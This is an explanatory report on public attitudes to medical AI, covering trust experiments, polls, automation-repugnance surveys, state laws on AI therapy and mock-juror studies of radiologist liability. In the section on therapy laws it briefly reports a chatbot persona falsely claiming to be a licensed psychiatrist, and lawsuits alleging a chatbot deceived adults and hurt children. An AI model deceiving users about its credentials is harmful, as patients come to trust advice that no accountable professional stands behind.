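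In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and they were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, they rated how trustworthy the answers were on a five-point scale without knowing the source. The AI's high-accuracy answers averaged 4.26, its low-accuracy answers 4.06 and the doctors' answers 3.85. The difference between the low-accuracy answers and the doctors' could be due to chance. Participants also said they were about as likely to follow the low-accuracy AI advice as the doctors'.

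The label "low accuracy" is milder than it sounds, because it covered any answer that most of the physicians rated as only "maybe" accurate or worse. Those physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. In a follow-up test, physicians who could see the source rated the AI's answers well below the doctors', while a different group who couldn't see it rated the two about equally. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been better than their label. The doctors' answers were short online replies, sometimes with typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's, so a doctor in a consultation would probably have earned more trust.

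Even so, the participants did not recognize the weaker answers as weaker. Current models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but a patient reading a fluent answer still has little way of spotting those that remain. Patients who care most about accuracy have to rely on others to measure it and report it honestly, so a preference for accurate AI can itself create a need for accountability, though from the tester or regulator and not necessarily from a doctor.

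In the third experiment, researchers told each participant that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them. They trusted the same answers less when told that they came from a doctor assisted by AI, so involving a doctor did not raise trust to the level people gave a doctor working alone. Only about 33 people saw each label, and the label had no detectable effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers.

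### Opinions in polls and use of chatbots

American polls suggest that people have become warier of medical AI while the technology has improved. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) reported that 42% of adults were open to AI in their care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024. The share who believed AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Each poll had about 1,000 respondents, so a ten-point fall is too large to attribute to sampling error alone.

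This fall in openness fits poorly with the transitional hypothesis and with the slow rise in acceptance that meta-analyses of experiments have found. Ravi Tripathi, the medical center's chief health informatics officer, attributes the fall to the usual cycle of hype and disappointment, and expects openness to rise again over the next two to five years as people learn what AI is useful for. Two polls are too few to test that forecast. People may also be more suspicious when asked about AI in general than when asked about a particular use. In surveys described in Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians over AI for diagnosis* (2026), only 17% of Americans trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems, but people were more positive about a specific tool that helps clinicians detect cervical cancer.

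Support for AI also depends on who is in charge. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reported on a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which more than half of Americans were open to AI analysing scans and lab results under a professional's supervision, but they were much less willing to let it lead the diagnosis. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), a survey across six continents, found that 73% of patients preferred decisions led by a physician, even if those decisions were slightly less accurate. Similarly, a small majority in the worked example above gave up some accuracy to keep the clinician.

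More people are consulting AI about their health on their own. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found in May that 29% of American adults did so at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, based on a June 2026 survey, found that 25% use chatbots to figure out what is causing their symptoms and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Even among people more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 21% use chatbots for health.

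Ohio State Wexner Medical Center reported that 51% of adults had made an important health decision using AI without consulting a professional. In Pew's survey, only 34% of adults had ever used chatbots for any of eight health purposes, so the 51% probably describes people who already use AI, not the whole population.

Many people consult chatbots without believing they are especially accurate. In an earlier Pew survey reported by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated chatbots' health information as extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found the chatbots very convenient. In a February and March poll by KFF (2026), 65% of people who had used AI for health advice in the past year said a major reason was getting an answer quickly. Only 18% said a major reason was that the information was as reliable as a health professional's. About one in five said they couldn't afford to see a provider,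 and a similar share had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

People's actions are usually better evidence of their priorities than their answers to pollsters. For example, KFF found that 41% of people who used AI for health advice had uploaded personal medical information, and most of those who uploaded it did so despite concerns about its privacy.

The gap between opinions about medical AI and use of chatbots is harder to interpret because the two concern different situations. Pollsters usually ask about AI that a hospital or doctor uses on a patient, often without giving the patient a choice. Healthcare Dive reported that 53% of Americans felt they had little or no say over this use of AI, and that nearly three-quarters thought it highly important for providers to tell them about it. Chatbot users decide when to ask and whether to follow the advice, much like the participants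 in Dietvorst's experiments who accepted a model once they could adjust its forecasts. They can also still see a doctor, and 58% of people who used AI for physical health advice told KFF that they later followed up with a health professional.

The people who did not follow up make up about 12% of American adults. Some will have had trivial questions, and others had no affordable doctor, so their choices are weak evidence that they would prefer a chatbot to an available doctor or that they don't care who answers for a mistake. But many people are evidently willing to manage without an accountable professional when seeing one is slow or expensive. Bracic and colleagues left those pressures out of their experiment. They told participants that every visit cost the same, and they did not vary the waiting time. If seeing a clinician had meant a three-week wait or an extra $200, the clinician's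 presence would probably have been worth less than 18.4 points.

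## Care work and the survey of 940 occupations

The experiment on skin rashes measured how much people valued a clinician's presence when AI made the diagnosis. In 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked whether AI should take over whole jobs. Their working paper, *Performance or Principle*, reports what 2,357 American adults thought about 940 occupations, from file clerks to clergy.

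Each person rated about ten occupations, which produced 23,570 ratings. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that people rated each occupation twice, first considering AI as it was then and again imagining AI that did the job better than humans at a lower cost. Friis and Riley developed a 1-to-7 scale of moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in a job is wrong whatever the benefits.

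The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with the AI of the time and 58% with better and cheaper AI. People still opposed automating about 12% because they found it morally repugnant. The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the five highest and five lowest scores.

| Most repugnant to automate | Least repugnant to automate |
| --- | --- |
| Clergy (5.91) | File clerks (2.17) |
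| Childcare workers (5.86) | Search marketing strategists (2.31) |
| Marriage and family therapists (5.64) | Transportation planners (2.38) |
| Administrative law judges and similar officials (5.62) | Switchboard operators (2.52) |
| Athletes (5.52) | Biostatisticians (2.54) |

The scores are less precise than two decimal places suggest, because only about 25 people rated each occupation on average. If each repugnance score averages that many answers, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, its margin of error is roughly 0.7. The top five could easily change order in a repeat of the survey, but the three-point gap between the two columns would almost certainly remain.

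People probably had different reasons for wanting humans in the top five occupations. A sprinter should be human because a race tests human speed, not because someone must be accountable. An administrative law judge, who might hear an appeal over disability benefits, has power over people who are entitled to reasons. Childcare and therapy depend on a relationship. At the other end of the scale, people hardly minded automating the work of biostatisticians, whose mistakes in a drug trial could harm thousands of patients. If repugnance mainly reflected a wish to hold someone responsible for serious harm, biostatisticians should have scored higher, although many respondents may have known little about what they do.

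Elsewhere in medicine and education, people's views were more mixed. Friis and Riley put school psychologists in a "moral friction zone", where AI is capable of the work but people reject it. People felt ambivalent about automating some other occupations, including sports medicine physicians. Home carers probably belong near childcare workers, since Friis and Riley list caregiving among the fields that stay off limits. None of these examples is a good guide to how people would feel about replacing nurses and teachers, who do so much besides caring.

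### How much resistance better AI removed

People remained ambivalent about nearly 42% of the occupations even when they imagined superior AI, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard article reposted by Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. The other 58% had public support, so the 42% must include the 12% that people found repugnant. Of every 100 occupations, then, 30 had support from the start, 28 gained it when people imagined superior AI, 12 stayed off limits on moral grounds, and 30 were somewhere in between.

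Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance to automation depends on how capable people think AI is, but their figures support a weaker claim. At first, 70 occupations in 100 lacked support for automation. When respondents imagined that the performance problem was solved, 28 of those 70, or two in five, gained support, and the other 42 still lacked it. Support may also have grown for those 42 without reaching the level that Friis and Riley required, so this count could understate the change.

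The 30 in-between occupations may matter most for medicine. People were ambivalent about automating the work of sports medicine physicians, nuclear reactor operators and bakers. Respondents might have doubted that any AI was safe enough for a reactor, valued the baker's craft, and wanted a physician who would answer for a botched treatment. Better AI would affect these reasons very differently, but all of them would produce the same ambivalent rating.

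The percentages also count occupations, not workers, so the 12% could cover a much larger or smaller share of jobs. Occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and employ disproportionately White and female workers. Friis and Riley warn that this resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between men and women.

### Whether the remaining objections are about principle

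Having the same person rate the same job twice is a sensible way to separate the two kinds of objection, because only the AI's ability and cost change between the ratings. If an objection disappears, it must have depended on one of those. Otherwise it may be principle-based, and the repugnance scale provides a separate check on whether it is a moral objection.

The method works only if people accept the premise that AI outperforms humans. People can easily imagine software that files documents better than a clerk, but it is much harder to say what it would mean for AI to outperform a priest or a childminder. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, a Poznań University of Economics and Business commentary on the survey, argues that some tasks cannot be reduced to their results, and that a funeral requires presence as well as a service. Someone who thinks human presence is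 part of doing the job well will find a better AI funeral director nearly a contradiction. Someone else may not believe that AI could ever comfort a grieving family. Both will still object in the second scenario, but only the first person objects on principle.

The survey could also have overstated the effect of better AI. People who rate a job and then rate it again with improved AI can see what the researchers changed, and some may raise their rating because they feel they should respond to the change. The imagined AI was also cheaper as well as better, so some of the extra support may have been due to the lower price.

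People may not act on principles they sincerely hold. Riley warned that it is easy to answer hypothetically, and that people may be less comfortable once automation happens. They could also be more comfortable, especially if the machine is free and available at night. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) found a mismatch between workers' stated wishes and their use of AI. The ten occupations whose members most wanted to automate their tasks accounted for only 1.26% of use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in December 2024 and January 2025. Some of those occupations may be small, or their tasks may have been unsuitable for a chatbot, so the figure is only a reason to be cautious about predicting behaviour from survey answers.

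### A machine carer with an accountable nurse

Objecting to a machine carer is different from wanting someone to be accountable for care. Suppose a robot in a care home washes, dresses and feeds an elderly man. A named nurse sets the robot's routine, checks on him every day, tells his family how any injury happened and could lose her licence if she neglects him. This arrangement would satisfy a daughter who wants somebody to answer for his care, but it wouldn't help one who can't bear the thought of a machine washing her father.

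If an agency sends a man a different carer every morning and ignores all complaints, he is cared for by humans, but nobody will explain a bruise or correct a mistake.

People do seem to distinguish unnaturalness from reduced accountability. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) asked 589 Americans to judge 12 each from a list of 100 ways of using or treating AI. Participants ticked whichever of five qualities they thought applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. They then rated how acceptable each use was. Together, the five qualities predicted very accurately which uses the public would accept. They were also relatively independent of each other, whereas people would have tended to tick "unnatural" and "reduces accountability" together if both described the same discomfort.

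Eriksson and colleagues compared different uses of AI but did not vary who was responsible for each one, so their results don't show that a responsible nurse would make the robot acceptable. The Harvard survey has a similar gap. About 94% of its respondents favoured using AI to assist human workers, but those workers would both do the job and answer for it. Respondents could have approved because they wanted a human to do the work or because they wanted a human to be accountable for it.

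### Fear of AI in 20 countries

Americans might be unusual in wanting to keep humans in these jobs. *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 500 people in each country about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Respondents rated how much each job requires eight traits, including warmth, sincerity, fairness and competence, and how far AI "at its full potential" could have them. They then rated how afraid they were of AI doing each job, from 0 to 100.

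On a 100-point scale, average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. For any one job, the countries' averages had a standard deviation of about four to six points, which is modest on this scale but much more than chance would produce in samples of this size. People in other countries therefore share Americans' unease about AI in these roles, although Americans feel it more than most. A Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, reported by IT-Online, likewise found that about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with a median of 34% across all the countries.

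The order of these fears is also partly shared across countries. AI judges were the most or second most feared in every country, which fits the high repugnance score for administrative law judges in the Harvard survey. Religious workers fit less well. Clergy had the highest repugnance score in the Harvard survey, but after allowing for how well AI matched each job's requirements, Dong and colleagues found no detectable difference between fear of AI religious workers and fear of AI journalists, which were among the two least feared in 17 of the 20 countries. Fear and repugnance can differ because a person may think a robot priest is wrong or ridiculous without being frightened of it.

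Dong and colleagues proposed that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the human traits the job requires. For each person and job, the researchers counted how many of the eight traits AI could have to the required degree. Fear was about one point lower for each additional match. If people reject an AI care worker because they think it cannot be warm, their objection is partly about performance, and it might fade if they came to see AI as warm. Not every objection to AI in caring jobs would then be a matter of principle.

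However, the explanation works far better for averages than for individuals. The number of matches accounted for about 40% of the variation in average fear between jobs and countries, but only 0.4% of the variation between individual answers. In Japan, China and Turkey, the relationship between averages was not in the expected direction. The model also substantially underestimated fear of AI judges, and Dong and colleagues do not settle why. One possible explanation is that people want someone who can give reasons and face an appeal.

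Before answering, respondents watched a one-minute video that used Siri, self-driving cars and online advertisements as examples of AI, so few of them were likely picturing today's systems. The survey also didn't compare responses to ordinary AI with responses to better AI. It therefore shows that unease about AI in caring roles is widespread, but not whether other countries have the same core of jobs that stay off limits however good AI becomes.

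### Laws against AI therapy

Therapists are near the top of the Harvard list, and several American states have since passed laws to ensure that humans keep doing this work. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on August 1, 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public or advertise it. They may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting work, such as keeping notes and finding referrals, but must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use".

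If AI helps with supporting work in a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive written notice and agree to it. Accepting general terms of use does not count as agreement. The Act also forbids licensed professionals to let AI do any of four things:

- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate with clients therapeutically
- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved
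- detect emotions or mental states

A violation can cost up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

The rule on treatment plans requires accountability, since AI may draft a plan if a professional checks it and takes responsibility for it. The ban on therapeutic communication goes further. A psychologist who read every message an AI sent to her clients, and accepted full liability for all of them, would still be breaking Illinois law. Her arrangement is equivalent to a robot carer working under a responsible nurse. The Act also makes no exception for an AI that proves as effective as a human therapist.

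Legislators had reasons for the ban besides the principle it appears to reflect. The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI, which is a concern about performance. The state also said it wanted to protect the jobs of qualified providers, according to MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025). A law meant partly to protect providers' jobs is weak evidence of what their clients believe.

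*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counts seven states with such laws by November 2026. The table draws on *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) for Nevada and on *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) for the laws passed this year.

| State | Signed or enacted | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nevada | June 5, 2025 | Companies may not offer AI built to deliver mental health care, or claim that it can |
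| Illinois | August 1, 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may not communicate with clients therapeutically |
| Tennessee | April 1, 2026 | Companies may not present AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | April 13, 2026 | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice |
| Colorado | June 3, 2026 | AI therapy chatbots are illegal, and therapists face limits on using AI |
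| Vermont | June 17, 2026 | AI may not deliver mental health services independently |
| Rhode Island | June 22, 2026 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may not make independent treatment decisions |

The laws described as bans differ widely. Tennessee's law targets false claims about qualifications. Vermont's restriction on "independent" delivery seems to leave room for AI that a professional supervises, so it is closer to a demand for accountability than the Illinois law. Utah chose not to ban such chatbots. Since 2025 it has required them to disclose that they are AI and has restricted what companies do with users' data. Lopopolo notes that a company that files a thorough safety policy with the state also gains protection against claims that it practised therapy without a licence.

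Legislators disagree about whether to prohibit AI therapy. Ibarra's *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (2026) reported that Senator Steve Padilla of California wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. The governor vetoed his bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). The division isn't simply partisan, since Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) found that both parties were interested in laws on AI and mental health.

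Pennsylvania relied on an older law when it sued Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, in May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence. A state investigator posing as a patient had found a character called "Emilie" that claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a licence number that the state says is invalid. A licence number means that a board has checked the doctor and can punish her, so a false one reassures patients when there is no doctor to hold to account.

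### Chatbots as emotional support

Many people already use AI for something close to therapy. In *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, Gawel (2026) reported that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, almost half had done so. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reported that about half of American adults use chatbots. If nearly a third of them did the same, that would be about one American adult in six. In *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice*, Gotkine (2026) reported that almost one in five adolescents ask chatbots for such advice.

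Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them*, found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support.

The people who object to AI therapists and the people who use chatbots for support may be largely different people, so chatbot use doesn't show that people abandon their principles when they need help. Even with an average repugnance score of 5.64, a sizeable minority may not mind AI therapists, and most AI users had not used it for mental health support. Someone can also ask a chatbot for advice and still consistently oppose replacing therapists, which is what the Harvard survey asked about.

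Lack of access to a professional probably explains part of this use, as it does for other health advice. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that adults who were uninsured, younger, Black or Hispanic were more likely than others to seek mental health advice from AI. Some people are therefore willing to manage without an accountable professional even for a job that the public considers especially human.

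The Illinois law restricts those who offer therapy and does not punish people for seeking comfort from software. It probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy. The awkward result is that an Illinois resident can confide in a chatbot that no clinician oversees, but a licensed therapist may not offer her one that the therapist supervises and answers for.

States are also trying to hold the companies behind general-purpose chatbots to account. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). New York's new law, which takes effect in January 2027, lets the attorney general seek damages or a shutdown when a companion chatbot behaves in prohibited ways with a child. Both routes require the company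 to answer for its chatbot's behavior, with no therapist involved.

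## Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

A malpractice jury, unlike most participants in the earlier experiments, decides after a patient has died or been disabled and a doctor has denied fault. In 2025, a Brown University-led team including Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird published an experiment in *NEJM AI* that gave 1,334 American adults a simple version of that decision.

Each participant read about a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. For 652 people it was a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and for 682 it was cancer in the chest of a patient who later died. Participants then answered one question, quoted in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025): "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering no meant siding with the patient.

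The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of each case. One didn't mention AI. In two others an AI system had also missed the abnormality, and in the last two it had flagged what the radiologist missed. One version of each pair added a fact about how often the AI was wrong. The table shows the share of jurors who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

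| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the bleed or the cancer in every version of the case. Adding an AI that had caught it raised the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. Adding an AI that had also missed it made no detectable difference.

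This reaction may be fair. A juror with no medical training can't easily tell whether a competent radiologist would have seen a faint bleed, and the AI's flag is evidence that it was visible. A doctor who dismisses a specific warning also looks more careless than one who never received it. Jurors might have reacted the same way to a warning from a human colleague, but the experiment didn't test this, so it can't show whether they gave the AI special authority.

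### Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong

The experiment uses two error rates. The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's alarms that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of cleared scans that contain an abnormality. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 brain scans. It flags 100, of which 50 show no bleed, so its false discovery rate is 50%. It clears the other 900, of which 9 show a bleed, so its false omission rate is 1%.

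Real systems can perform much like this. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* examined a bleed detector at a British company that reads scans remotely. The AI missed 16 bleeds and raised 69 false alarms. Combined with the audit's miss and false-alarm rates, these counts imply that about 42% of the scans the AI flagged had no bleed (the false discovery rate) and about 1.4% of the scans it cleared did have one (the false omission rate).

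In the brain bleed case, jurors were less likely to side with the patient when they heard the relevant rate. When the AI had flagged the bleed, telling jurors that half its alarms were false cut the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result with no AI. When the AI had missed the bleed, telling them about the 1% rate cut that share from 50.0% to 34.0%. Jurors may have reasoned that the scan must be hard to read if such a reliable system had also missed the bleed.

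The rates mattered less in the cancer case, where they lowered the share by about six or seven points. With roughly 136 people in each version, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggested that jurors may have seen one condition, or the harm it caused, as more severe than the other.

In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein says people often fall into "thinking that AI is magic", and that learning about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. The experiment didn't measure what jurors believed about AI, but this explanation fits the brain bleed results.

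However, the correction could also mislead jurors, because a 50% false discovery rate makes the AI sound no better than a coin toss. In the example above, 59 of the 1,000 patients have a bleed, so an alarm raises the probability that a patient has one from about 6% to 50%, which is a good reason to look again. The 1% false omission rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because an AI that cleared every scan without analysing any would be wrong about only 5.9% of them.

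In a trial, each side would choose the figures that helped it. Using the same 1,000 scans, a patient's lawyer could truthfully say that the AI catches 85% of bleeds and classifies 94% of scans correctly, and the radiologist's lawyer that half its alarms are false. The mock jurors heard at most one of these figures, with no opposing expert to put it in context.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's answer

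In March 2026 the group published a follow-up in *Nature Health* that varied how the radiologist worked. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor needed a scan to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding. The AI flagged the scan, but the radiologist reported no bleeding, and the drug left the patient with irreversible brain damage.

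In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient after the single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading.

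Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, points out that the second figure is close to the 56.3% from the earlier experiment's version without AI. The radiologist rejected the AI's finding in both versions, so Carey's suggestion that jurors were punishing doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp it can't be right. Jurors may have given credit for forming an independent opinion, or simply for looking twice. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice after seeing the flag, would help separate these explanations.

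AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether a double reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the bleed too. In the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein described a trade-off between extra reading time and lower liability. Participants knew that the radiologist had looked twice but not how carefully, so a hurried first look might give a hospital some of the same protection while doing little for patients.

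Virtual Radiologic, an American company that reads scans remotely, goes further and runs its AI only after the radiologist has signed the report. According to Carey, if the two disagree, a second radiologist reviews the difference and can send the case back, but the first radiologist decides whether to change the report. This guarantees an independent first opinion, but a radiologist who stands by a wrong report may have contradicted a colleague as well as the AI.

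### Doctors who accept or reject treatment advice

When choosing a treatment, a doctor can depart from ordinary medical practice as well as from the AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested the effect of both with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and her doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher score means a lower risk of liability.

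In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with members of the public in the United States and Germany. They also recruited 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts where American courts use juries. The table shows the average scores by the dose the patient received and whether the AI had recommended it.

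| Who judged the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

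The first two columns describe doctors who gave the same dose and caused the same harm. In 2020, Americans rated the doctor 1.22 points lower if the AI had recommended a different dose. The drop was the same for doctors who gave the unusual dose. Giving the unusual dose instead of the standard one lowered a doctor's rating by only 0.68 points, so the AI's support affected ratings almost twice as much as following ordinary practice did. Some legal scholars had expected the reverse, because malpractice law has traditionally favoured customary care.

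Tacconelli and colleagues found the same general pattern among Americans three years later and concluded that it is stable over time. But the penalty for departing from the AI had fallen from 1.22 points to 0.42. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The drop is only weak evidence against that prediction, because the rating question was worded differently and the 2023 analysis excluded nearly half of the American participants, mostly for failing checks or not finishing.

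German physicians also seemed to give the AI considerable weight. Averaged over the two doses, they rated a doctor who contradicted it about 0.50 points lower, compared with 0.19 among the German public, who cared more about whether the dose was standard. Replacing juries with medical experts may therefore not remove the pressure to follow AI advice.

Neither experiment included a doctor who worked without AI, so the scores don't show whether agreeing with the AI protects doctors or disagreeing exposes them. The radiology experiment did include one, and the penalty for disagreeing was the clearer effect.

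### Blame for hospitals and for the AI itself

Patients can also blame the hospital, especially if no doctor made the decision. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked about 300 people, nearly all in the UK, to judge a hospital after a patient was harmed. Participants held the hospital most responsible when an AI had acted alone (average rating 5.80), less when a doctor and an AI had worked together (5.10), and least when a doctor had acted alone (4.67). Their stated likelihood of taking legal action followed the same order (5.46, 4.82 and 4.23).

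A second study of 602 people compared three ways for a doctor to work with AI, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. When the AI did the main task and the doctor had only limited oversight, ratings of the hospital's responsibility averaged 5.68, about the same as when the AI acted alone (5.59). When the doctor reviewed or built on the AI's answer, the average was 5.38, still not reliably different from AI alone. The average fell to 4.87, close to the 4.82 for a doctor alone, only when the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's input.

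Many human-in-the-loop arrangements resemble the first two kinds, neither of which clearly reduced the blame on the hospital. Dietvorst's experiments with token adjustments suggested that ceremonial oversight might reassure people. That reassurance may not last after an error, when people start asking what the doctor did.

The results show that people readily hold an organisation responsible for a decision no human made, but not that they want more accountability overall when AI is involved. The ratings covered only the hospital, and participants may have blamed it less for a doctor's mistake because they blamed the doctor instead.

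When a survey lets people name several responsible parties, the clinician usually comes first. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, asked who was responsible for a wrong diagnosis made with AI's help. Of the respondents, 77.4% named the clinician, 49.5% the AI's developer and 28.3% the healthcare institution.

A non-medical experiment suggests that advice from a human or an AI shifts only part of the responsibility away from the decision-maker. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) used a scale on which 50 meant that the adviser and decision-maker were equally responsible, and higher scores meant that the adviser was more responsible. When decision-makers had followed advice to be generous, the average score was 37.5 for human advisers and 35.0 for AI advisers. Participants punished decision-makers no less for following a human's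 advice than for following an AI's.

Some people blame the AI itself, which cannot be a defendant or pay compensation. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave American mock jurors cases about a voice-cloning scam, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Jurors divided the fault among the AI, the company that deployed it, the person who used it and the victim. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

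One juror originally assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI removed from the list, this juror gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%. The company's share fell even though the AI was its own system. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Much of this was rescaling, because the remaining shares had to total 100%. After allowing for that, blame still shifted toward the victim or user in 27% of these judgments.

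In a hospital, the user would often be the doctor. Nguyen and colleagues connect their result to the "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for how the human operator nearest to an automated system can get the blame. Jurors in medical cases may react differently, because the cases in this study involved ordinary users without professional duties. Still, the doctor is an obvious person to blame when jurors can't blame the machine.

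### The incentive to agree with the AI

Jurors in these experiments hold the human responsible but judge the human's conduct against the AI's findings, which gives radiologists a reason to defer to the AI. In the example of 1,000 scans, a radiologist who correctly dismisses the 50 false alarms gets no credit from a jury, because nobody sues over a correct reading. But dismissing one of the 50 real bleeds could end in court, with the AI's flag as evidence. If the radiologist can't tell which alarms are real, it may be legally safest to act on all 100.

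Baird made this argument in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, and added that patients face anxiety, extra scans and higher medical bills as a result. Extra caution can also be dangerous, because a stroke patient whose doctors wrongly believe there is a bleed may not get a drug that could dissolve the clot.

None of the radiology experiments included a doctor sued for following a false alarm. If jurors punished that mistake as severely as dismissing a warning, doctors would have a much weaker incentive to defer to the AI. In the chemotherapy experiments, the closest evidence, people judged doctors who accepted harmful advice more leniently than doctors who rejected good advice. The incentive shrank or disappeared when jurors in the bleed case learned about false alarms, or when the radiologist had read the scan before seeing the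 AI's answer.

Radiologists still don't seem to trust AI much. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 of them about a tool for finding brain bleeds. About half trusted it when it agreed with their own reading, but only two trusted it when it didn't. But a doctor who distrusts an alarm can still order another scan to be safe. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false alarms made inexperienced readers more likely to recommend follow-up examinations, although that could reflect trust in the AI rather than fear of a lawsuit.

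Better AI will probably strengthen the incentive. The false discovery rate helped radiologists most in the bleed case, but if only 5% of alarms were false, it would start to help the patient's lawyer. On this reasoning, doctors would remain accountable as AI improved and would face more blame for wrongly overriding it. No experiment has yet compared jurors' reactions across a range of false discovery rates.

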